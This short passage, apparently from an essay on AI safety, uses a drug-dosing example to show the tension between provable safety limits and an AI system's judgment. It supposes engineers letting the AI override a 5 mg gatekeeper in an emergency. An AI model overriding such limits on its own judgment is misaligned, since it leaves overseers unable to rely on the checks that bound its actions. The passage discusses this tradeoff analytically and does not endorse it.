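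Even an AI system with excellent judgment would be hard to prove safe. Smith wrote in 1985 that "correctness and responsibility don't coincide", and the drug system is an example. If the AI system learns that a patient has swallowed a poison and that the antidote is a single dose of 8 milligrams, a gatekeeper with a limit of 5 milligrams will block this dose just as it would block a mistaken one. Engineers could let the AI system override the limit in an emergency, but then the proof would no longer hold, and they would have to trust the system's judgment about what counts as an emergency.
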